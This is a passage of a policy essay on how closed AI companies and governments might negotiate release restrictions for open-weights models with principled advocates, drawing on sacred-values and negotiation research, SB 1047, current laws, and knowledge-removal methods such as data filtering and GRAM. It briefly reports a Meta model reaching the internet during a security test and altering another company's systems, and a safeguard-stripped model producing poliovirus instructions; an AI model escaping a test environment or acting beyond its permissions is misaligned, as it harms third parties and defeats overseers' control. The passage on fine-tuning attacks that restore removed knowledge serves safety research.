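In his reply to the industry letter, Dario Amodei tried to argue for testing on terms that supporters of open weights might accept. He denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban and wrote that open-weights models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good" that costs nothing beyond the computing power to run them. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in some areas and give customers more control. He also opposed stopping American businesses from using Chinese models, because legitimate American businesses are seldom the ones likely to misuse a model.

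Amodei then proposed mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks (the last being the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend). He praised industry proposals to exempt the weaker models typical of startups and universities. He wrote that whether open models pose more risk should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". His argument resembles two of Atran and Axelrod's methods because it changes the context from software freedom to public safety and attributes risk to individual models instead of to open models as a group.

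However, the post has serious gaps as an appeal to principled advocates. The benefits it concedes are mostly practical ones for businesses, developers and researchers. It doesn't mention users' freedom. It discusses concentrated power only in the hands of authoritarian governments, mainly China's, so it offers no reassurance to an advocate who worries about Anthropic's own power.

The proposed test would also stop more open models than closed ones, even though the same rule applies to both. If a closed model fails, its developer can add filters, monitor customers and perhaps sell it anyway. The developer of an open model can't rely on those measures after release, and Amodei himself wrote that guardrails are very difficult to apply to open weights. The unequal effect may be justified if open models are riskier, but the negotiator should acknowledge it before an advocate notices it.

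Amodei's other proposals probably made his praise for open models harder to believe. He called for an end to sales of powerful chips to China and a crackdown on large-scale distillation. He argued that both would slow an authoritarian rival, and that limiting chips would also hamper the training of models beyond the reach of American law. Since Chinese developers publish many of the best open models, supporters of open weights could reasonably expect these measures to reduce the number of such models.

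Published reactions focused on Anthropic's motives. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reported that critics accused the company of talking down open models to protect its business from cheaper competition. PPC Land describes the post as effectively a reply to David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, who had written that leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Mozilla's Krikorian responded to the substance of Amodei's post, arguing that cutting off a closed lab's customers does nothing about models from elsewhere.

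There is no sign that the post won over a prominent advocate, and the industry letter kept gaining signatures. But people who were quietly reassured had little reason to write about it, and nobody surveyed advocates before and after. The post may also have been meant mainly for officials. Both sides could still use it, since a company that has publicly called harmless open models a public good would find it awkward to oppose releasing one that had passed its test.

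### Borrowed values and suspicion

The accusations against Anthropic point to a weakness in the experiments, which is that participants knew nothing about who wrote the articles they read. Feinberg and Willer suggested in 2013 that conservatives may have assumed a fellow conservative wrote the text about contamination. If that is why reframing works, it will work less well in a negotiation, where everyone knows who is speaking and what they sell.

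A negotiator can argue from the advocates' values without being dishonest, for example by saying, "You care about concentrated power more than I do, and I think this test would help you prevent it." The advocates can then judge the argument on its merits. It would be dishonest to pretend to share the value or to offer an argument the negotiator believes is false. Open-weights advocates have written records of what companies and officials said before, so they are likely to notice if one suddenly claims to share their values.

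Using a value for selfish ends can also damage the value itself. *Instrumental Use Erodes Sacred Values* (Ruttan and Nordgren, 2021) reports seven studies of how people react when they see somebody invoke a sacred value out of self-interest. Observers then saw the value as less sacred. In some of the studies they were also less willing to donate to related causes, and in the last they were less opposed to trading the value off against other things. Ruttan and Nordgren think that such uses change people's idea of how others normally treat the value. Such uses also cause less outrage than an open offer of money, so people don't defend the value.

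A cynical negotiator might welcome this, because advocates who held openness less sacred would be easier to bargain with. But safety can lose its sacred status too, and a tragic trade-off requires both values to be sacred. If closed companies keep citing catastrophic risk when they want protection from competitors, the public may come to see safety as another sales argument. Nvidia and other companies that profit from open models may be doing the same to openness. Committed advocates could well be less affected than ordinary observers, since they have more invested in the value and are quicker to take offence.

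A company can show sincerity by giving something up for a principle. In *Using social values for profit cheapens* (2021), Ruttan describes a company as having a real commitment to sustainability when it is "actively taking on a cost". Anthropic has done this for other principles. According to PPC Land, it refused the Pentagon's demands in February 2026 to remove its safeguards on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government then labelled it a supply chain risk. That is good evidence that the company will sometimes put a principle before revenue, but little evidence of its commitment to open models. Publishing the weights of one of its older models once the model has passed the test would be more convincing.

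### When the advocate disputes the risk

Reframing can change which values people think a decision involves, but it can't establish the facts the decision depends on. An advocate who believes that a model adds nothing to what a biology textbook already explains will see a delay with no benefit rather than a tragic choice between openness and human life, however carefully the negotiator describes it.

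Amodei and the signatories of the July letter disagree about this kind of fact. The signatories argue that defenders need abilities comparable to attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Amodei replied that biology may favour attackers, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence takes years. His example is plausible, but it is a better reason for testing biological abilities than for restricting open models in general. It also describes what a sufficiently capable model might do, so it doesn't show that any particular model is dangerous.

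Amodei proposes letting tests settle the matter. This works only if both sides trust the test, and a person who thinks the risk is negligible may regard even a short test as an unjustified burden. A negotiator could make testing easier to accept by starting with an open model that is already public. No release would depend on the outcome, so advocates would have nothing to lose by helping to design the test and choose the testers. Both sides could write down in advance which results would change their minds. If either side says that no result would, the disagreement is not about the evidence.

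## Do recognition and symbolic concessions open the way to agreement?

An advocate who accepts that a model is dangerous still has to reach an agreement with people they may distrust. In the West Bank and Gaza experiments, absolutists were less angry about a deal when the other side added a symbolic concession, such as recognition or an apology. Political leaders in the same conflict later said that such a gesture could open negotiations but could not settle them. Laboratory studies of less bitter disputes also suggest that respect helps people who disagree about values, though the benefits vary between experiments.

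### Why a gesture might reduce opposition

One explanation is that symbolic concessions show respect. Before Israel withdrew its settlers from Gaza in 2005, Prime Minister Ariel Sharon berated them for wasting the country's money and endangering its soldiers. *Sacred barriers to conflict resolution* (Atran, Axelrod and Davis, 2007) quotes a US National Security Council official who said Sharon later regretted this and thought he should have called the settlers Zionist heroes making yet another sacrifice. The settlers would still have lost their homes, but their prime minister would have acknowledged that the loss mattered. The story is second-hand, and nobody knows whether kinder words would have calmed the settlers.

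The other explanation is that people find a sacrifice easier to accept when their opponents make one too. In several of the experimental deals, the other side gave up a claim that it also held sacred. Ginges and colleagues didn't test respect and shared sacrifice separately. The distinction matters for open weights because respect is much easier to offer than a sacrifice. If only shared sacrifice works, expressing respect for the value of openness will achieve little.

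Some gestures seem to help even though they are easy to make. In 1971 an American table tennis team visited China and lost match after match. Few Americans cared, but the sport was a matter of national prestige in China, and Atran and Axelrod think the visit contributed to the breakthrough in relations between the two countries. They contrast it with the French ban on headscarves in state schools. To most Americans, lifting the ban would be a small courtesy to Muslims, but many French people believe it would violate the equality of citizens. A gesture is easy only when it doesn't conflict with the values of the person making it. A closed AI company can admit that users have good reasons to want control of their software, but it can't declare that every model should be open if it believes that some could kill people.

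### What political leaders said about recognition

In February 2007, Atran, Axelrod and Davis put possible peace deals to leaders in Syria, Israel and the Palestinian territories, and asked 14 of them to confirm their statements for publication. Mousa Abu Marzook, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected a deal that did not grant Palestinian refugees a right of return. When the researchers added American aid for rebuilding, he replied, "No, we do not sell ourselves for any amount." He considered an Israeli apology important, but only as a beginning, because something also had to be done about the houses and land Palestinians had lost.

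The researchers asked Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, whether he would seriously consider a Palestinian state along the 1967 borders if all the major Palestinian factions recognized the Jewish people's right to a state. He said yes, but the Palestinians would have to show that they meant it and change their textbooks. He also wanted the border adjusted so that shoulder-fired missiles could not reach Israel's main airport. The newspaper article *How Words Could End a War* (Atran and Ginges, 2009) quoted his answer without the part about the airport, which made recognition seem more powerful than his full answer did. Hamas never offered the recognition, so nobody learned whether he would have kept his word.

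A symbolic concession alone made many absolutists in the surveys more open to a deal, but the leaders wanted more. They treated the concession as a condition for starting serious talks about land, security and compensation. This makes sense because leaders have to answer for what happens after a deal. Open-weights advocates may differ in the same way. An apology might satisfy a developer who is angry about being called reckless, but an organization such as the Open Source Initiative would still want to know what the proposed rule required.

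The order of concessions can also matter. In 1951 Israel badly needed money, but it refused to discuss compensation from West Germany until the Germans publicly expressed contrition for the murder of European Jews. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer did so in parliament that September, using a text the two sides had negotiated beforehand, and talks about compensation followed. Similarly, a computing grant might offend advocates less if it followed an acknowledgement of what they were giving up. But Israel's need for money must have made the apology easier to accept, and most open-weight advocates don't face that pressure.

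Recognition can even change which issues are sacred. Ariel Merari, formerly Israel's chief hostage negotiator, told the researchers that after the Palestine Liberation Organization recognized Israel, most Israelis no longer saw ruling the West Bank as a matter of survival. An advocate who was sure open models would remain legal might likewise start to treat a release date as an ordinary detail.

These interviews are weaker evidence than the surveys. The researchers had no comparison group, and politicians have reason to sound flexible to visiting American academics. A gesture may also lapse when the leader who made it leaves office. At talks in Taba in January 2001, Israel offered to acknowledge some responsibility for the refugees, and Palestinian negotiators then softened their demand that it accept full responsibility. Within weeks the United States and Israel both had new leaders, who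 wanted to revise what their rivals had done.

### Apologies that failed

Half-hearted apologies can fail to improve relations, or make them worse. In 2000 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright seemed to apologize to Iran for past American offences, but a memorandum added that control of Iran's military, courts and police remained "in unelected hands". A former Iranian diplomat told Atran and colleagues that Iran's leaders took this as a call for a coup. In 2004 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld offered his "deepest apology" to the Iraqis whom American soldiers had abused at Abu Ghraib prison, then blamed a few soldiers whose behaviour he called un-American. Many people in the Arab and Muslim world dismissed the apology as insincere.

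Conduct can also undo an apology. Japan repeatedly apologized for its atrocities in the Second World War, but Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi also visited the Yasukuni Shrine, which honours Japan's war dead, including 14 Class A war criminals. China dismissed the apologies and practically froze relations.

Atran and Axelrod conclude that an apology must be sincere and followed by consistent actions. Adenauer's success complicates the advice about sincerity, because his speech was arguably as evasive as Rumsfeld's. He claimed that the overwhelming majority of Germans had abhorred the crimes against the Jews and taken no part in them, which was at best too generous to his country. But the Israelis had seen the text in advance, and Germany went on to pay reparations. People may forgive careful wording if they helped to write it and action follows. Atran and Axelrod also suggest trying out an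 apology in private first, which a company could do by showing a draft to a few of its critics.

The audience for a concession also matters. In 2007 Israel approved a textbook, for Arab children only, that described the war of 1948 as a catastrophe for many Palestinians. Teaching Jewish children the same history would have been a stronger signal. By this standard, a closed company's praise for open models means little in a blog post for developers but more in testimony to lawmakers who want to restrict those models. Anthropic's post of July 27 was at least public, which counts in its favour.

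Publicity can make real help look selfish. After the 2005 earthquake in Kashmir, villagers told Atran that the American helicopters and aid agency signs showed the United States was trying to buy their support. They praised the Cuban doctors who had treated patients in remote villages and left without speeches or signs. A closed company that funded safety testing for small open developers would be wise to leave its name off the programme, though it would have to disclose the funding somewhere, because secrecy would look worse.

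### Experiments on negotiating over values

Psychologists have also studied milder disagreements about values. Kouzakova, Ellemers, Harinck and Scheepers found in 2012 that people took a conflict more personally, and saw less common ground with their opponent, when it concerned values rather than resources such as money. Their 2014 paper, *At the Heart of a Conflict*, reports that people's heart and circulation showed the pattern typical of a threat during a conflict over values, and the pattern typical of a challenge during one over resources. The conflict over values also made people more concerned with preventing losses.

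In *Coping with conflict*, a later experiment by the same research group, 36 male students argued about whether to sublet an apartment. Half were told to argue about whether subletting was fair, a question of values, and half about whether it was profitable, a question of resources. Each then watched a recorded opponent take the opposite side. On a seven-point scale, the students who argued about fairness rated the interaction as less pleasant (3.29 against 4.04) and were more inclined to force their own view through (4.18 against 3.50). They liked the opponent about as much as the other students did. The sample was small and the students never negotiated, but the disagreement was the same in both groups, so the difference in ratings came from the reasons the students gave.

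One response is to discuss practical interests and leave values out. Illes (2021), in *Between a rock and a hard place*, notes that this helped people see more common ground in the 2012 research. She also interviewed 19 Dutch mediators. One warned that asking people to give up part of their values would "definitely function counter-productively" and advised looking for a solution that left room for both values. Other mediators avoided techniques that gave values too much weight. The mediators had no agreed method. Of the 15 techniques that at least one mediator considered counterproductive, nine were in use by some of the mediators.

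*Activating an integrative mindset improves the subjective outcomes of value-driven conflicts* (Schuster, Harinck and Trötschel, 2022) describes a 2017 study in which Harinck and Druckman tried several ways of helping negotiators who disagreed about values. These negotiators were at a disadvantage compared with people negotiating over resources. The disadvantage disappeared when they spent time beforehand thinking positively about the other person, a technique called other-affirmation. It remained when they were encouraged to see a shared identity or made to consider the costs of negotiating. If this holds for negotiations about AI, a sincere compliment about the other side's work would be a better opening than "we are all developers."

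The way negotiators show respect may need to suit the mediator. Harinck and Druckman (2019), in *Values and interests*, compared explicit and implicit affirmation, each with a directive mediator and with one who mainly helped the parties talk. Implicit affirmation with a directive mediator produced the best joint results. Schuster and colleagues caution that people in professional disputes may be reluctant to compliment an opponent.

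Schuster and colleagues tested a different approach, advising negotiators to be collaborative, curious and creative. In their study, 253 people played the manager of a travel company who had to agree with a rival company on four of 12 hotel sites. Some read the advice before negotiating. Half were told that their company cared about sustainable travel, and the others that its customers wanted nightlife. The rival was a computer program that steered everyone towards the same efficient deal.

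| Satisfaction with the same deal (1 to 7) | No advice | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating for sustainability | 4.79 | 5.22 |
| Negotiating for nightlife | 5.47 | 5.32 |

Without the advice, people who negotiated for a value were clearly less satisfied with an identical deal and had less respect for the other negotiator as an equal. The advice removed both differences, but it did not make these negotiators better at trading. An efficient trade lets each side win on the sites it cares about most. On average, people negotiating for sustainability used 2.68 of their eight proposals on sites that neither side particularly wanted, compared with 1.71 for the nightlife group.

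Participants who were given a value looked for middle ground more often than the others did. This is some evidence against the gloomier view of the psychologist Carsten De Dreu, who told Social Science Space that in conflicts over truth "there is no middle ground, no trade-off". But the participants had held their value for only a few minutes, as part of a game. A person who has defended software freedom for decades may be far less willing to compromise. The experiment is more useful as a warning that people can resent a favorable deal, which matters when an agreement depends on their continued cooperation.

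### When both sides hold something sacred

Some supporters of restrictions on open weights are probably absolutists too, with a rule such as "never gamble with other people's lives" that they would not break for any economic benefit. The American surveys on the moralization of AI included no questions about open weights, so they don't measure how common such a rule is among the officials and researchers who want limits.

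Each side can therefore insult the other without realizing it. To an open-weights absolutist, an offer of computing power sounds like a suggestion that freedom can be bought. When an advocate of open weights says that cheaper AI for startups outweighs a small risk of an epidemic, a safety absolutist hears that lives can be traded for savings. The Open Source Initiative's acknowledgement that freedom for everyone includes freedom for evil people is honest, but it could sound to a safety absolutist like indifference to the victims.

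Disagreements of this kind tend to escalate. According to Political Science Now's *Different Values, Different Consequences*, people regard moral values as objectively true, so they can feel threatened by disagreement and want to correct or exclude the person who disagrees. Sherman, Brookfield and Ortosky (2017), in *Intergroup conflict and barriers to common ground*, argue that people resist settlements partly to defend their sense of self. Partisans also tend to overestimate how far their opponents reject the partisans' own most important values. An advocate may wrongly assume that a safety researcher doesn't care about freedom, and the researcher may wrongly assume that the advocate doesn't care if people die.

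Finding out what an argument is really about can take time. Illes describes a man who complained to a mediator about his neighbours' noise but turned out to be worried about domestic violence next door. Two groups arguing over whether a safety test should last two weeks or six may likewise disagree about whether anyone has the right to stop a release, in which case changing the number of weeks would not help them.

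People who hold these two absolute rules disagree more often than the rules require. A rule against gambling with lives gives no reason to restrict a model that everyone agrees is harmless, and a rule that users may run any program they have does not require a developer to publish a dangerous one. The hardest case is a safety absolutist who demands proof of zero risk, because no test can provide it. A negotiator could ask what level of risk this person accepts from biology laboratories or closed models. The answer may well be above zero, as it was for some of Baron and Leshner's participants who had first insisted on no harm at all.

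Advocates could make a symbolic concession of their own by naming an ability that would make it wrong to publish a model's weights. The signatories of the July letter admit that there are risks but do not say that any of them would be a reason to withhold a model. Both sides could issue their statements together to avoid a quarrel over who yields first. Atran and colleagues proposed such an exchange to Israeli and Hamas leaders in May 2007, in which each side would renounce a false claim about the other. Leaders on both sides agreed that it could be a psychological breakthrough, but fighting among Palestinians in Gaza ended the discussions.

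### What closed companies and governments could concede

The concessions below are illustrative. Some are material as well as symbolic, but none rewards advocates for giving up openness. The last column is a judgement about how a sceptical advocate would probably react.

| Concession | Symbolic or material? | Would advocates believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| A closed company admits that limits on open models would increase its profits | Symbolic | Probably, because the admission weakens its own case |
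| A government acknowledges that people have good reason to want control of their own software | Symbolic | Only if its later rules are consistent with this |
| A closed company publishes everything it has asked officials to do about open models | Mostly symbolic | Yes, if officials publish their records too |
| A closed company takes the same tests, and stops using a model internally if it fails | Both | Yes, if outsiders run the tests and report the results |
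| A closed company lets an outside body limit how it uses its most powerful models | Material | Only if the company can't dismiss or overrule that body |
| A government promises not to use early access to models for surveillance | Material | Probably not, because outsiders could hardly check |

Admitting a commercial interest is the easiest of these concessions to make, but a company could easily spoil it. If Anthropic or OpenAI wrote, "We would make more money if strong open models disappeared, so please check our evidence carefully," a critic would find this hard to attack. If the company instead wrote, "Some people question our motives, but safety has always come first," it would repeat Rumsfeld's mistake of apologizing and defending himself at the same time. The admission would give both sides a reason to discuss the company's evidence, though it would not make that evidence any better.

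Closed companies' agreement to take the same tests as open developers is more persuasive if failing hurts them about as much. Extending the rule to internal use would make the sacrifice more equal. A closed company would then be giving up a lot, since a model it can't sell may still be valuable for its own research, and that loss would make the concession believable.

Limits on a closed company's power would appeal most to advocates who fear concentrated power, because they would get part of what they want. The limits would appeal less to someone whose main concern is the user's freedom. A government's promise about surveillance should matter a great deal to Gladstein's dissident, but the dissident has learned not to trust government promises that can't be verified. Governments may do better to start with something they can demonstrate, such as publishing the rules for who sees a model during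 a review.

### Who should ask for the restriction?

A respected open source developer may persuade advocates better than a competitor could, though *Social values as arguments* treats the effect of the source as an open question. The paper suggests that people may pay less attention to an appeal to values from a group they dislike, or may distrust what the group means by those values.

Research on proposals is clearer than research on arguments about values. People often think less of an offer because an opponent made it, which the psychologist Lee Ross called reactive devaluation. In an experiment from the 1980s, Ross and colleagues asked Americans about a plan for nuclear disarmament. About 90% thought it was even-handed or good for the United States when they believed it came from President Reagan, compared with 80% when it was attributed to unnamed policy analysts and 44% when it was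 attributed to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Attributing the plan to an adversary lowered its ratings far more than attributing it to a neutral source, so open-weight advocates might receive a proposal from an independent scientist nearly as well as one from an open source insider.

The history of free software also suggests that an insider can get a proposal a fair hearing but can't win support for one the community finds unacceptable. Debian insiders proposed both the firmware exception, which the project accepted, and Dunc-Tank, which divided it. Coraline Ada Ehmke's standing in open source did not win acceptance for the Hippocratic License.

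Credibility may depend more on what a speaker stands to lose. A developer who has published powerful models and then withheld one can warn of danger without seeming to attack competitors. Z.ai was in this position when it delayed GLM-5.3, although a Chinese company might have trouble persuading American officials. A closed company is more believable when it says something that helps its rivals. If Anthropic tested a strong open model and announced it was safe to publish, advocates would have little reason to suspect its motives and might take its next warning more seriously.

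An insider developer who argues for limits also risks losing standing with other advocates just by joining the talks, and accepting a fee from a closed company would greatly increase that risk. The developer needs to be free to publish their objections and have enough influence to change the proposal. Otherwise, other advocates will reasonably conclude that the government or company recruited the developer only to win support for a decision it had already made.

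## Which release restrictions could be agreed, and on what terms?

Advocates asked to accept a release restriction will want to know what they have to give up. A two-week test limits openness very little if the developer then releases the weights, while a ban ends it. Terms also differ in how much they depend on consent, which matters because one developer who publishes can defeat an agreement that everyone else keeps.

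### What each term asks of an advocate

The table below is a judgement about how four kinds of supporter would probably see six terms. It assumes that the negotiator wants to prevent mass deaths and offers no payment, because adding a grant could turn any of the terms into a sale. A term is tragic if it weighs openness against lives, and taboo if it seems to sacrifice openness for somebody's profit or political control.

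| Term | Commercial supporter | Scientist | Opponent of concentrated power | Defender of user freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tests for open and closed models | Routine | Routine | Routine if outsiders run them | Routine |
| Delay with a fixed end | Routine | Routine | Routine | Routine |
| Early access for outside researchers | Routine | Routine, even welcome | Tragic, since somebody picks the insiders | Routine if full release follows |
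| Withholding above a stated danger level | Routine, at a price | Tragic | Tragic | Tragic |
| Licensing | Routine, at a price | Tragic | Taboo | Taboo |
| Outright ban | Routine, at a very high price | Taboo | Taboo | Taboo |

Testing a model takes only time and money if the result has no consequences. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, makes a good case for testing open and closed models alike in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). He recounts that Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy argues that it makes no sense to exempt the new version from testing just because Meta will distribute it differently.

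The test can't be identical, though, because anyone can remove an open model's safeguards. Testers need to examine the model without them. OpenAI did this in 2025, when it delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss and fine-tuned it to perform malicious tasks. It concluded that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than existing models and released it. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI used its own standards without outside oversight, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba soon published similar models without presenting comparable tests.

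A fixed delay before release resembles an embargo on disclosing a software flaw. If the date cannot move, the weights come out even if testers find a severe danger on the last day. The parties should decide beforehand whether the delay only gives defenders time to prepare or whether somebody can extend it, and on what grounds.

Early access gives scientists part of what they want, but copies of the weights can leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on the message board 4chan. Letting researchers work on the developer's own computers reduces that risk but makes them less independent.

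Withholding a release is the first term that demands a real sacrifice from a principled advocate, but some advocates seem willing to discuss it. *Responsibility follows control*, whose author is "firmly in the open-weights camp", says the disagreement is less about whether open weights can create risk than about when the risk justifies restricting a release. An advocate who frames the disagreement this way has probably accepted that some level of risk might justify a restriction.

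A negotiator could offer legal protection for everything below that level. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for open weights. A safe harbour usually protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. The advocate would then give up some openness to secure the rest. Baron and Leshner's participants found this kind of exchange easiest to imagine.

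Release restrictions may also be needed to protect openness. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts that if criminals did enough damage with open models, everyone would panic and ban them. Petropoulos and colleagues similarly warn that one misuse could end openness altogether. An advocate could accept a limit now to avoid a ban later, but this argument will sound like a threat if it comes from an official who could impose the ban.

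Under a withholding rule, a developer may publish a model unless a test shows danger, whereas licensing requires official permission first. Defenders of user freedom would object to having to ask, even if officials granted every licence. A ban leaves them nothing to negotiate about, and it has few powerful supporters. Anthropic and Nvidia, which were on opposite sides of the July letter, both rejected blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Advocates may still interpret milder proposals as bans. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good.

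### Open models that know less

Advocates would have to give up less if developers could make the published models safer. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests isn't enough, because users can edit the weights to remove this safeguard. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked an open Chinese model, whose safeguards somebody had removed, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model produced instructions, though this doesn't show that they would have worked. Two newer methods try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

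The simpler method is to remove it from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They came from EleutherAI, which later signed the July letter, the British government's AI Security Institute, and other places. They searched the training text for terms taken from papers on biological threats. The strictest filter dropped every document with at least two of the terms, which was about 8% of the main training set. In the last stage of training, a milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that contained the terms. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

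The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects but much worse on questions related to biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing knowledge by training them on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant to learning it, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps.

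That is a big improvement, but a determined attacker could go further. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, and the researchers acknowledge that running it for longer would cost little more. They think good training text would be harder to get, because the collection they used was part of a project that cost more than $200,000.

The filtered models could also find dangerous information in a scientific paper if an attacker supplied one with the question. Circuit breaking, a second safeguard that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, helped against this. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the papers. The experiments used small models and multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones, so they don't measure whether a much stronger model could help someone build a weapon.

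The newer method, GRAM, lets a developer keep the knowledge in some copies of a model and remove it from others. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic, describes how it works. The researchers added small modules to a language model, one for each sensitive subject. When the model learned from virology papers, for example, training always updated the virology module but only sometimes updated the rest of the model. Most of the specialist knowledge therefore collected in the module, and deleting the module removed much of it.

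In one experiment, researchers used a method called GRAM to give a model with 800 million parameters separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on its subject, and one training run could produce five versions of the model that would otherwise need five runs. When half the training data had no subject labels, GRAM did better than filtering the data. The researchers scored each version by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to match its performance. On the subjects they wanted to remove, GRAM scored 0.60 and filtering 0.85, where a lower score means better removal.

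The largest GRAM model had 5 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 560 times as many. The attempts to restore deleted knowledge used about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of the amount in the *Deep Ignorance* attack. Roland and colleagues also caution that larger models remained better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. They add that they don't yet know how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions, and that Anthropic has not used the method in its products. Some subjects may be too entangled with others to separate. Virology is a fairly distinct field, but finding security flaws draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually* also raises the possibility that a strong model might work out what developers had removed.

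Neither filtering nor GRAM restricts what users may do with the copy they receive, so both should suit defenders of user freedom much better than a licence that forbids some uses. The scientist loses access to a model with knowledge of virology, although a vetted laboratory could get a fuller version. An opponent of concentrated power has reason to prefer filtering, because it removes the same knowledge from the developer's own model as from the public's, whereas GRAM lets the developer keep the dangerous modules for itself.

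### What the changes to SB 1047 achieved

California's SB 1047 tested whether changing a bill can win over open source critics. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the bill would have made developers liable when their models caused or materially enabled "critical harms" and required them to be able to shut a model down completely. Developers can't shut down copies on other people's computers, so critics feared that the shutdown requirement would make it impossible to publish a large model's weights.

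Wiener responded by limiting the shutdown duty to models that the developer still controlled. A later amendment exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning somebody else's model from a developer's duties. In August he dropped a proposed new regulator and criminal penalties for false statements, and largely limited the attorney general to suing when harm had happened or was imminent.

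Anthropic, which had asked for several of the changes, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the main open source critics were not persuaded. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI had jointly raised concerns that August, and Mozilla still warned of harm to open source after the legislature passed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September for a different reason, saying it covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security.

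This doesn't prove that the critics were absolutists, because the amendments left a serious practical problem. The $10 million rule protected the person who fine-tuned a model, but the original developer was still responsible for cheap modifications it couldn't see or withdraw. That remained a strong reason not to publish a model. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped the shutdown duty and the special liability for critical harms and focused on published safety plans and incident reports. It met less opposition, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

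### Current law and pending bills

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets lighter rules for open models unless they pose "systemic risk". A developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights under a free licence can skip some technical paperwork, though it must still have a copyright policy and summarize its training data. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether the weights are open or closed. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to order a model's withdrawal, but this does not remove copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

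Some open-weight developers can accept these terms. Mistral signed the voluntary code that explains how to follow the Act, although Meta refused to. But the rules differ a lot between countries, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer should release an advanced model openly.

American state laws mostly require disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on asking developers to publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53 defines deployment to include making a model available for copying or modification, so it covers publishing weights, but it doesn't require developers to get permission. The most extensive requirements in California and New York apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A young foreign developer could build a very strong open model and earn too little for them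 to apply. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, set the threshold at $50 million.

Part of that draft became the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four cosponsors on July 23 (*Congress moves at tech pace*). Two days earlier, Senator Mark Warner had introduced a bill for testing before deployment (Tech Policy Press, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By early December, there were three major federal proposals (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). All three would let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in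 place.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | What it would mean for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Less paperwork for weaker open models, and the same duties as closed models for the strongest |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety plans and incident reports, but no permission needed |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Similar, with 72 hours to report a serious incident |
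| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Pending | Government could block a dangerous model, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Pending | Approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against others |

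The MONITOR Act is the clearest example of licensing, and principled advocates would probably resist it most. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act could revive the dispute over SB 1047 if it makes developers liable for copies that other people have modified.

The federal government has so far tended not to restrict open weights. *The open weight paradox* recounts that an earlier export rule let developers publish weights without a licence because the Commerce Department judged that the benefits outweighed the risks for the time being. In August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the White House's voluntary review would exempt lower-cost open models.

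A licensing law might also be challenged in court. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that there is no general free speech right to distribute weights, because people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly give instructions to machines (*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, 2024). His distinction is reasonable, but *The open weight paradox* treats constitutional protection for code as a real limit on regulators. A government unsure of winning in court has another reason to seek agreement.

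### One published copy is enough

An agreement to withhold a dangerous kind of model works only if everyone who has such a model complies. If ten developers can each build one, and each independently has a 95% chance of complying, the chance that none of them publishes is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of developers and how likely each is to comply.

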